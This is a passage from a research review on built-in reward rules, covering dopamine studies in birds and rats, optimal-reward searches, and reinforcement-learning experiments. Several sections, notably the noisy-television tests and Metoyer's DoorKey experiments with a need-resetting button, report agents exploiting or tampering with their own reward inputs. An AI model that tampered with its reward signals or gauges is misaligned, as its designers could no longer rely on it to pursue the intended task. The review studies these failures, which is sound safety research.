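Kasdin and colleagues also say that proving causation will require switching dopamine on or off for particular syllables in young birds. Less precise interventions already suggest that dopamine matters. The review *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young finches with depleted dopamine in Area X copy their tutors poorly. In *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) found that young birds need both dopamine and another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, but that only dopamine tracks the quality of the song. Adults seem to need dopamine as well. In the preprint *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) suppressed dopamine signalling at the start of song sequences, and the birds' song gradually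 deteriorated.

The comparison between the bird's song and the target song may depend on a brain area that receives input from the auditory regions and sends signals to the dopamine neurons. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues, 2014) found that neurons in this area respond to disruptive sounds only while the bird sings, and that damage to the area impairs learning. Researchers don't yet know how the brain stores the target song or computes the difference.

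### A built-in rule with a learned standard

The finch's rule seems to be something like "a closer match to the remembered song is good". A young bird has to hear that song first, so the rule can be innate even though its standard comes from experience. Some of the standard may be innate too. Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016, *Mind the gap*) had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches. The young birds copied their foster parents' syllables but separated them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches.

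The standard may also change with the situation. Kasdin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Roeser and colleagues, who found that dopamine error signals in finches adjust to social feedback during courtship. So a male that sings to a female may be learning from something other than how well his song matches his tutor's.

A single fixed rule that takes the body's sodium level into account could explain the salt experiment, making the lever repulsive, then attractive, then less attractive again. A change in a rule's input is easy to mistake for a change in the rule itself, especially when nobody can inspect the rule directly.

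If a machine learned its standard from examples, this would bring back part of the problem that built-in rules were supposed to avoid. Someone would have to provide the examples, and the agent would treat them as correct, just as a finch with a poor tutor learns a poor song even though its learning rule works well.

### Disagreements about dopamine

Much of this evidence depends on interpreting dopamine as a reward signal or a prediction error, which not everyone accepts. *Putting desire on a budget* argues that dopamine mainly affects how hard an animal will work. Changing an animal's dopamine doesn't change which food it prefers when food is freely available, but more dopamine makes it work harder for its preferred food when getting that food takes effort. Berridge separates "wanting" a reward, which he connects with dopamine, from "liking" it. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction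 errors* (2025) reviews evidence that the same dopamine signals help animals learn associations between events as well as how valuable those events are.

Salt appetite is hard to explain simply. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons respond differently to the taste of salt when an animal lacks sodium. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect the animals' appetite for salt, so the brain can evidently turn this need into behaviour without those receptors.

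Dopamine also fluctuates when no need or goal is apparent. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023), researchers recorded mice moving around an open space with no task, cues or explicit reward. Dopamine rose and fell with the mice's movements, and manipulating it changed how they combined those movements into sequences. If every rise in dopamine counts as a reward, the claim that all behaviour comes from reward learning becomes true by definition. Some motivation clearly arises before learning. The mice with silenced gut nerves still liked sweetness, and the salt-deprived rats wanted the lever before any new experience had taught them to.

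These objections concern which internal signals carry reinforcement and how much of behaviour depends on it. None of them implies that the reinforcement comes from an external reward function.

### Brain stimulation, giant eggs and drugs

In the 1950s, James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place in an open field where it had received electrical stimulation through an electrode in its brain. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that he and Peter Milner quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and the rat worked for it energetically and persistently. They never confirmed the electrode's position, but an X-ray suggested that the tip was in or near the septal area. Later researchers got especially vigorous lever-pressing by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres. According to *Dopamine and Beyond*, rats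 will choose this stimulation over food and water.

The current reinforces the rat's presses without relieving any need, so the limit that drive reduction places on total reward doesn't apply. The rat never reaches a point where another press brings no reward. The electrode produces the effect of a reward without any of the outcomes that the rat's built-in rules evolved to detect.

The experimenters, not the rats, implanted the electrodes, delivered the first stimulation and supplied the lever. This fits Turner's view that a trial-and-error learner has to stumble on a reward before it can learn to seek it. The experiment also shows how strongly the learner may seek the reward afterwards. Wild rats have no access to their own reward circuits, which may be part of why their built-in rules serve them well. A program that can edit its own files would not have that protection.

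An animal's built-in rules can also fail when nobody has interfered with its brain. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), the biologist Niko Tinbergen described an oystercatcher that, given a choice between its own egg and a much larger artificial one, tried to sit on the artificial one. A preference for bigger eggs does little harm if no egg in the nest is ever enormous, so there was no selection pressure for an upper limit. Tinbergen's example concerns what triggers an instinctive behaviour, not what reinforces a learned one, but a reward rule based on size would have the same flaw.

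Addictive drugs may exploit built-in rules in more than one way. *The Neurobiology of Addiction* distinguishes the euphoria that rewards drug use from the relief that comes when another dose ends withdrawal. The drive-reduction formula rewards this relief, but it also penalizes the growing need during withdrawal. Relief can therefore explain why an animal in withdrawal takes the next dose, but not why the habit would be rewarding overall.

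Other accounts attribute addiction to a fault in learning. In a 2004 model by David Redish, a drug adds directly to the prediction error. The error from food disappears once an animal has learned to expect the food. If a drug always adds 0.5, the error never falls below 0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the value of taking the drug rises by at least 0.05 with every dose. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* points out that such models struggle to explain why people with addictions may work hard for a drug while reporting that they place little value on it.

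Robinson and Berridge would explain this by distinguishing wanting from liking. They argue that if a change in the brain can make a cue for disgusting salt attractive, a similar change could make cues for an already pleasant drug almost irresistible. Their rats received no addictive drugs, so the salt experiment makes this idea plausible but doesn't test it.

*Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* quotes a broader evolutionary account, that drugs "induce a false signal of a fitness benefit". On this view, the signal is false because it no longer goes with survival and reproduction, which natural selection favoured. The animal's built-in rule registers a reward whether or not the drug helps the animal survive or reproduce, and the animal learns from that reward in the usual way.

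## Simulations that search for the best built-in rule

The rules that make food or a well-sung syllable rewarding to an animal evolved by natural selection. Animals whose rules led them to useful behaviour left more offspring, which inherited those rules. Researchers can imitate this process on a computer by trying many rules and keeping the ones whose learners perform best.

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the evolution of creatures that inherited neural networks for judging how good a situation was. Each creature learned how to act from those judgements. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, classify the evolved networks as a secondary reward function. The creatures were born with something like a value function, which animals mostly have to learn. Singh and colleagues wanted to find the primary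 rewards that such learning starts from, and to define what makes one reward function better than another.

### The optimal-reward framework

Their definition needs a learning agent $A$, a range of environments with probabilities $P$, a space $R$ of reward functions that the agent could have, and a fitness function $F$ that scores a whole life. To test a reward function, the experimenter gives it to the agent, puts the agent in a randomly chosen environment, lets it learn for a lifetime and scores the resulting history. The best reward function has the highest average score:

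$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle} \big[ F(h) \big]$$

Here $E$ is an environment, $h$ is the history of the agent learning in that environment with reward function $r$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. For the cleaning robot, $F(h)$ might be the number of days on which the floors were clean. The robot never receives this number and learns only from $r$.

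The search over reward functions finds rules that suit what the environments have in common, and the agent learns the details of its own environment. If every house has a charging dock, the search can find a rule that makes charging rewarding, but the robot has to learn that the dock in this house is under the stairs.

The space $R$ always includes a fitness-based reward function, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness rises, so the best reward function in $R$ can't do worse. The experiments test how much better the best one can do and what it rewards.

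### Paying for water and for opening boxes

The first experiment used the Hungry Thirsty task that Booth and colleagues later gave to their experts, in which a thirsty agent cannot eat. The agent used Q-learning for a life of 75,000 steps. Its fitness was the number of steps without hunger, so drinking earned none directly. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one did best:

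| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized a hungry agent more if it was also thirsty, and fitness was highest when this extra penalty was 0.04 per step. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more often, but they rewarded this so much that the agent ate too little.

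The simplest fitness-based reward, a positive number after a meal and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Booth and colleagues counted the same form as correct, and its best policy is the right one, so a reward function can describe a task correctly and still be hard to learn from. Singh and colleagues suspect that this one gives the agent too little push to explore. The agent's value estimates start near zero. If each hungry step brings a negative reward, every action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it tries them all. A reward of zero doesn't have this effect.

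In another experiment, which Singh and colleagues describe more fully in their 2010 paper, the grid contained two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, while the box was half-open, because the food escaped after that. An open box closed with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000.

The best of 54,000 reward functions for that version gave a hungry agent −0.05 on most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half-open. The agent therefore did best by opening boxes during the half of its life without food. It learned the way to both boxes and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best fitness-based reward had to learn after step 10,000 that boxes mattered, and it mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Going back and forth between the two brings more food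 because the trip usually takes less than the ten steps that a box takes, on average, to close.

The best rule looks like a taste for play, although fitness depends only on the number of meals. When the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps, the best rule even gave a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for the half-open box itself.

### An agent that cannot see its food

The largest gain came from an agent that planned with a learned model that took no account of where it had already looked for food. The agent lived in a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. It could see a worm only from the same square.

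Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

$$r = \beta_F\, \phi_F + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second term rewards novelty. Repeating an action after two steps earns half of $\beta_c$, and repeating it after a hundred earns 99 per cent.

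| Weight on eating, $\beta_F$ | Weight on novelty, $\beta_c$ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0 (random behaviour) | 0 | 60.5 |
| 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent that received reward only for eating did worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted food wherever it had found food before, so it kept checking the same place. The winning rule, which weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as food, made the agent search systematically without correcting its model.

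### Why the best rule differs from fitness

Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) applies the framework to engineering, replacing evolutionary fitness with the designer's goals. In one of its simulated worlds, the designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Worms are easy to get, because the agent only has to find their corner and stay there. To catch a fish, it has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it.

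Sorg searched for the best reward function for lives of different lengths. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, so if it lives for 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it can learn but has too little time left to benefit. For these lives, the best reward function gave a large reward for worms and a large penalty for fish, which reverses the designer's preference. From 26,000 steps on, it rewarded fish and penalized eating worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait. With the designer's values, fishing was worthwhile only in lives of about 40,000 steps, even after Sorg added the best constant to them.

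Sorg proposes that a different reward helps by compensating for the agent's limits. An agent that could always find the best policy under the designer's reward would gain nothing from any other. Sorg tested this in the corridor world, this time with a visible worm, by varying how many steps ahead the agent could plan. With no planning, the agent acted at random whatever its reward was. With eight steps, it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and no reward beat the designer's. A different reward helped only between these extremes, where it sometimes improved performance as much as two or more extra steps of planning did.

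The right rule also depends on how the agent is limited. Another agent could not tell apart the two squares of a dark room, so it kept going in and out of the same side, expecting to emerge on the other. Sorg gave it a rule that penalized places where its model predicted badly, with a small bonus for trying new things. The agent's average rose from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step, close to the most an agent could eat while avoiding the room. With rounded weights, the same rule also worked in a world where a fan blew the agent off course. This is modest evidence that one built-in rule can serve several tasks, since both worlds were small grids with a single bad spot.

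Sorg's explanation implies that a fixed built-in rule chosen for a weak learner can hold back a stronger one. The reward function that suits a life of 25,000 steps keeps the agent eating worms however long it lives. An agent with the reward function for 26,000 steps starts more slowly but overtakes the first.

### Faster ways to search

Trying every reward function works only if the list is short. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead used genetic programming, which changes and recombines small programs over many generations and keeps the fittest. In early results on one small task, Hungry Thirsty, the evolved programs beat the best function from the exhaustive search, partly because they could use any number, not just those on a preset list. On the same task, adding up to four meaningless variables to the programs' inputs slowed the search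 only a little.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adjusted the reward function while the agent was learning. Their agent has policy parameters $\theta$ and a second set of parameters, $\eta$, that define its intrinsic reward. After each stretch of play, it updates both:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J^{ex+in} \qquad\qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta\, \nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex}\; \nabla_\eta \theta'$$

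$J^{ex}$ is the expected return from the task's own reward, such as a game score, and $J^{ex+in}$ also includes the intrinsic reward. The method updates the policy to increase both kinds of reward, but updates the intrinsic reward to increase only the task's reward. The last factor, $\nabla_\eta \theta'$, measures how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have changed the policy update just made. The factor before it measures how that change in the policy would have affected $J^{ex}$. The method ignores the effect of $\eta$ on earlier policy updates.

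The learned reward improved performance on most, but not all, of the 15 Atari games and several simulated robots tested. For the Atari games, Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of settings for the new reward and plotted the best results, which somewhat favours their method. Their reward function is not strictly a built-in rule, because it changes during the agent's life and needs the game score to do so. A designer could freeze it after training, but the score would then no longer correct it.

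### Selection without a fitness score

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, removed the explicit fitness function. Their simulated agents move around a flat world, gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and simply by staying alive. An agent with little energy is more likely to die, and one with a lot is more likely to have a child. The risk of death also rises with age. A child receives 40 per cent of its parent's energy and a slightly mutated copy of its parent's reward function:

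$$r = w_{food} \times (\text{food eaten}) + 0.01\, w_{act} \times (\text{strength of movement})$$

The two weights stay fixed for life, so this is a built-in rule in the full sense. The agent learns everything else by reinforcement.

Starting from random weights, populations evolved a positive reward for food. Movement uses energy, so Kanagawa and Doya expected a negative reward for it. Some evolved weights were slightly negative, but others were strongly positive, even though an agent rewarded for moving can waste energy and forage badly. Rewards for movement were smaller when food was scarcer or its location sometimes changed, while a large surplus of food stopped rewards from evolving.

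The simulation also offered poor food, worth a fifth of a normal item, and poisonous food, which reduced the agent's energy. The rewards for these foods tended to be unstable. Selection appears to fix a rule firmly only where mistakes are harmful and frequent, and to leave much of the rest to chance. A designer who evolved a robot's rules this way could not rely on sensible rewards for rare events, including dangerous ones.

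### The designer's choice returns as the fitness function

Someone who uses a search to avoid writing a reward function still has to write a fitness function. They also have to choose the environments and the possible rules, and those choices affect what the search finds. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the searches found good weights for reward features that people had chosen. The researchers let the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that a preference for opening them could emerge, and they set the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. They included novelty in the foraging experiment because they had worked out that the agent would need to keep exploring.

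Sorg explicitly assumes that designers know what they want, and sets aside cases such as a self-driving car that drives on the shoulder because nobody thought to forbid it. Searching for the best rule does not solve that problem. If the cleaning robot's maker scores simulated robots by the dirt they collect, the search will favour rules that make robots empty out flowerpots. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also covers this case, with the fitness function as the proxy.

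Even so, a fitness function can be easier to get right than a reward, because it only has to score finished lives, not guide learning along the way. The number of worms eaten worked well as a measure of fitness, even though rewarding the agent for each worm nearly starved it. Fitness can also depend on facts the agent cannot observe. For example, the maker could have people inspect every room of a test house, which would be far too expensive to do after each step of the robot's working life. The robot receives no fitness signal while it works, so it can't tamper with one, but it can still tamper with the gauges its built-in rule relies on.

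Kanagawa and Doya leave selection to birth and death, so they do not need to write a score. They still choose a criterion, because the rules of their simulated world favor agents that survive and reproduce. To get robots that clean floors, someone would have to arrange for cleaning to help them survive or have more offspring.

### Treating means as ends

The winning rules directly reward water, open boxes and novelty, which are all means of getting food. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how harmful this can be, using an example with three states. The common state is worth 0 to the person the agent serves, the middle state −1, and the goal a large number $M$. The agent can stay or try to move on. A move from the common state succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. The agent can move from the middle state directly to the goal,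 but after reaching the goal it returns to the common state.

When $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns $100 - 1 = 99$, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do for the person.

The reward function could also credit the middle state for leading to the goal, giving it 5 instead of −1. A full round would then earn $105/102$, about 1.03 per step, while staying in the middle state would earn 5. The agent would therefore go to the middle state and never leave, and the person would get −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any credit above 0.99, less than 1 per cent of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

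Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this example. They mix the true reward $r$ with the value function $V_*$ in the proportions $1-\beta$ and $\beta$. For any $\beta > 0$, the best policy under this mixed reward gets stuck in the middle state if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

The trouble arises because, in this environment, the agent cannot return often to the states with high reward but can linger in a state that has high value and low reward. Something similar happened in the game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function that researchers had trained on human preferences. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real reward functions will rarely be exact mixtures of this kind.

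They cite Singh and colleagues' work as an example of evolved rewards that include means as well as ends. But a search offers some protection, because it scores each rule over the agent's whole life. A rule that makes an agent drink all day leads to few meals, so it scores lower than a rule with a smaller thirst penalty. In the boxes experiment, the agent also couldn't linger in the rewarded state, because a box stayed half-open for only one step.

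This protection extends only to the environments in the search. The best foraging agent ate 409 worms in 10,000 steps. Each worm was worth 0.147, so the agent earned about 0.006 per step from food, while it could earn up to 0.989 per step from novelty. Suppose that in its small grid it repeats each action about every 50 steps, and that a door then opens onto a large area without food, where it can go 1,000 steps without repeating itself. Its reward for novelty would rise from 0.969 to 0.988 per step, a gain about three times its reward from food. Its best policy under the rule would be to explore the empty area and never eat again. The rule worked in the small grid only because an agent that kept exploring there would inevitably find worms.

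A designer can avoid the trap by rewarding progress instead of position, as in the safe form of reward shaping that Ng and colleagues described. In the three-state example, the agent would gain 5 on entering the middle state and lose 5 on leaving it, so staying there would earn nothing extra. Drive reduction comes close to this form, so it largely avoids the trap too. But Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of shaping rewards fades as the agent learns. Shaping could not have given the foraging agent the lasting change in behaviour it needed, because its model would never improve enough to find the worms. The designer would have to repair the agent's memory or accept a rule that rewards exploration for its own sake.

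## Experiments in which artificial agents exploit built-in rewards

The foraging agent that abandons its food for an empty area is hypothetical, but researchers have run real tests of the same kind. In these tests, an agent can get its built-in reward either by doing something useful or by easier means.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose only reward was the error in their predictions of what they would see next. Without ever receiving the game score, the agents scored more than an agent acting at random in 70 to 75 per cent of 48 Atari games. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the pattern of bricks gets harder to predict with every hit. When the agent runs out of lives, the full wall comes back. The agent has seen that wall many times and can predict it well,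 so it earns more reward by staying alive.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents do well in these games because the games' designers keep showing something new to players who make progress. In a few games where exploring has little to do with the score, curious agents did worse than agents that acted at random.

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) measured how closely built-in rewards track task reward in three Atari games and Minecraft. Across 26 pairings of an agent with a game, task reward had a correlation of 0.49 with information gain and 0.41 with empowerment. Both measures correlated more strongly (0.79 and 0.66) with the overlap between the images the agent saw and those human players saw. But these correlations come from recordings of agents that were not directly pursuing information gain or empowerment, and they may not hold once an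 agent starts to optimise either measure.

To test how a curiosity reward can fail, Burda and colleagues built a nine-room maze that gave agents a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. Agents with only this reward never found the room, while those that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the room reliably with enough training.

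One type of agent in this test predicted only the image features that help identify the action it had just taken. This should protect it from noise it can't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. It didn't help with the television, because the agent's own action changed the channel.

Burda and colleagues point out that events can stay unpredictable without being truly random, either because the agent's model is too simple or because the agent can't see everything that matters. A cleaning robot rewarded for encountering unpredictable events could therefore spend its day watching a cat if its model of cats is poor.

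### Rewards that resist noise

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the reward for prediction error and the noisy-TV problem to papers that Schmidhuber published in 1991, along with the first remedy, which was to reward the agent when its errors shrink over time. Another remedy is to count visits and reward the agent for reaching rarely visited states. This works in small grid worlds, but many environments have too many different states to count.

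Later remedies have had mixed success. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent with a modified novelty reward was still drawn mainly to the television, but watched it less than before. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) tested agents in three mazes with traps for curious agents. Agents rewarded for prediction error did worse when the traps were present, but agents rewarded for revising their internal estimate of the situation, a reward close to information gain, did not.

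Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to learning progress. To stop the model from appearing to improve on pure noise, they test it on readings it has not yet learned from. A second network, $g$, predicts how large the error would have been before the model's last update. The reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \text{MSE}_t$$

where $o_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ is the action, and $\text{MSE}_t$ is the current model's mean squared error on the next observation. The network $g$ predicts the logarithm of the earlier error, so the two terms are on the same scale.

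Suppose an update reduces the robot's error about the brightness of the kitchen from 60 to 54. Its reward is $\log 60^2 - \log 54^2$, or about 0.21. The faulty hallway lamp is always either 50 brighter or 50 darker than the robot's best guess, so the error is 50 before and after the update, and the reward is zero however long the robot watches.

In one test, Hou and colleagues used a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random readings. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited.

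| Reward | Visited without noise | Visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress, as measured by Hou and colleagues | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features linked to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Prediction error minus the expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Noise reduced exploration the least when the reward was learning progress, but two of the other rewards in the table led to more exploration without noise. A designer who expects little noise might reasonably choose a different reward. Learning progress led to the most exploration in the noisy version, but that lead is uncertain because each figure averages only five training runs and the results for learning progress varied widely.

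### A button that satisfies every need

An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward by watching television, but an agent rewarded for reducing its drive can earn no more in total than the drive it started with. Metoyer tested whether this limit keeps an agent at its task when it can satisfy its needs by pressing a button.

The agents acted in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns a task reward of nearly 1 if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it takes all the time allowed.

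Each agent also had three needs: to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Every need started at 0.5, grew a little on each step and could not exceed 1. A new view reduced the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door reduced the matching need by up to 1. The drive was the sum of the squared needs.

Both worlds have a seventh action, called "done", that normally does nothing. In half of the main comparison, Metoyer made this action reset all three needs to zero. The agent could take it at any time without penalty. Taking it at the start of an episode earned a reward of 0.75, equal to the whole starting drive. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is input tampering.

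Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Each condition had 20 training runs of two million steps, and a run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training. Some runs also used normalization, a common option that rescales the learning signal within each small batch of experience.

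| World | Growth of each need per step | Normalization | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Over the four DoorKey conditions, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it.

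The needs helped as long as the agent couldn't reset them by pressing a button. With normalization on, agents that had only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Agents that also had slowly growing needs solved it in all 20, but when they could reset those needs, they solved it in only 1.

### Why this was a failure of learning

Here a perfect learner would finish the task, unlike in most earlier experiments on reward hacking, where the exploit earns more reward than the task. An agent that doesn't finish can earn at most 0.75 in an episode. One that presses the reset once and then walks to the goal in 17 steps earns 0.75 for the reset and about 0.97 for the task. If its needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing relieves them on the way, it loses about 0.03. Its total is then about 1.69, more than twice the most it could earn without finishing.

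Metoyer checked this on 200 random layouts of each world. On every layout, at least one route to the goal earned more than 0.75. When the reset was available, the best routes found included one or two presses of it and still finished the task.

In DoorKey, the trained agents picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent, and they usually wandered until time was nearly up. Their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from relieving them.

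The trained agents pressed the reset button at rates close to random, so they did not appear to be addicted to it. A random agent takes each of the seven actions on about 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed the reset on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when their needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when they grew quickly. With normalization on, they had pressed it much more often early in training, at 25 and 71 per cent after 200,000 steps. This fits Turner's account, in which an agent repeats whatever has just earned it reward. But a second press straight after the first earns nothing, so the agents had little reason to keep pressing that often.

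Metoyer proposes an explanation but did not test it. Even a random agent presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, so its needs never have time to grow and it already collects nearly all the reward for relief. It can learn little from that reward beyond when to press. Reaching the goal would earn much more, but a random agent seldom gets there, and the frequent small rewards for relief may obscure the rare large one.

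The training records are consistent with this. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with a reset reached the goal at least once, and half had reached it by about step 27,000. But of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before their success declined. The others seem to have reached the goal by luck without learning from it.

### Charging for the button

Metoyer also tried subtracting a penalty from the agents' task reward for each press, in DoorKey with slow growth and normalization on.

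| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, a random agent would lose about 9.1 in a full episode, far more than it could earn by any means. With a penalty of 0.01, it would lose only 0.91. Every agent solved the task with the higher penalty, but they learned more slowly than agents without a reset, and in 7 of the 20 runs the agent still pressed at least once per episode on average.

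The result surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that with a penalty of 0.1 per press, 17 of the 20 agents would keep tampering and only 3 would solve the task. In a simplified version of the world, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, but Metoyer had expected the trained agents to keep pressing at much higher penalties.

A penalty like this works only if the designer can tell when the agent is tampering. That was easy for Metoyer, who had supplied the reset. The designer of the robot with needs would have to detect a jammed battery gauge before penalizing the robot for it, and a designer who could do that could ignore the gauge's reading instead.

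### Agents that kept picking up the key

Some agents exploited their needs without a reset. In DoorKey, an agent can relieve its need to pick things up by dropping the key and picking it up again. With normalization on, no agent made a habit of this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. This habit explains the 9 unsolved runs without a reset in the earlier table.

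The habit didn't benefit the agents that had it. At a growth rate of 1/20, they kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum, so they lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode from their needs. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training, but almost all of them later stopped.

Before each round of experiments after the first, Metoyer wrote down predictions, which grouped into 23 hypotheses, and 9 of these failed. One of the failed hypotheses was a formula that used the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the reward to predict how often agents would form the habit. According to the formula, lowering the discount factor should have nearly eliminated the habit, but 7 of 10 agents still had it, the same as before. Another was that agents got stuck in the habit because they hadn't yet found the goal. But when they started in the goal room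 early in training, 10 of 20 agents formed the habit instead of 9, which is almost no difference. Metoyer also expected the habit to appear in KeyCorridor, but it did not last there.

Metoyer also predicted that needs that grow back would speed up learning, but agents whose needs never grew learned just as fast. When Metoyer removed the needs for picking things up and opening doors, the remaining need for new views did worse than a standard novelty reward (at best 11 of 20 runs solved, against 17). Most of the benefit therefore came from rewarding the agent for getting the key and opening the door. Those are steps in the task, and a person had chosen the two seemingly general needs to fit them.

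These results may not generalise far. Metoyer used one learning algorithm and kept almost all its settings fixed apart from normalization. One of the fixed settings encourages agents to act randomly, which could matter a great deal when the failure consists of random behaviour. The worlds were small, and the reset was always one action away. A real robot might need many steps to reach its own gauges, so it would be less likely to discover tampering by accident. The check that finishing yields the most reward came after the experiments, and it assumes that the agent can see the whole layout, but the agent saw only a seven-by-seven area.

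### The case for bounded objectives

The experiment is relevant to a proposal for making AI systems safer. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö propose grid worlds for testing agents whose objectives are bounded and based on needs. In Metoyer's summary, the argument for such objectives is that they give an agent less incentive to take extreme actions. For example, a robot that needs a full battery gains nothing from a second one, whereas a robot that earns a point for every unit of dirt always gains by finding more.

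Metoyer's results are consistent with this argument. Finishing the task brought the most reward, as the argument requires, and tampering couldn't change that. The agents failed anyway, so a sound objective doesn't guarantee that training will produce an agent that pursues it well. A benchmark that never lets agents tamper with their own needs would not detect this kind of failure.

One comparison favours bounded rewards. With normalization off, Metoyer gave some agents a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door change, with no limit on the total. All 20 learned to exploit it, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. None of the agents with needs did so under the same setting. The failure of the agents with a reset was also fairly harmless. They wandered around with their needs met, which does not serve the goal of opening the door but is not the extreme behaviour that bounded objectives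 are meant to prevent.

### A fixed rule that rewards recovery

Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, reports a more encouraging result. Li's agent receives only observations, which can include readings such as pain or energy, and no reward from its environment. One network learns to predict the next observation. A fixed formula then looks at how the prediction errors change in the steps after an action:

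$$C = 1.35\,(n_1 - n_K) - 0.38\,\bar{n} - 0.75\,\max(0,\; n_K - n_1)$$

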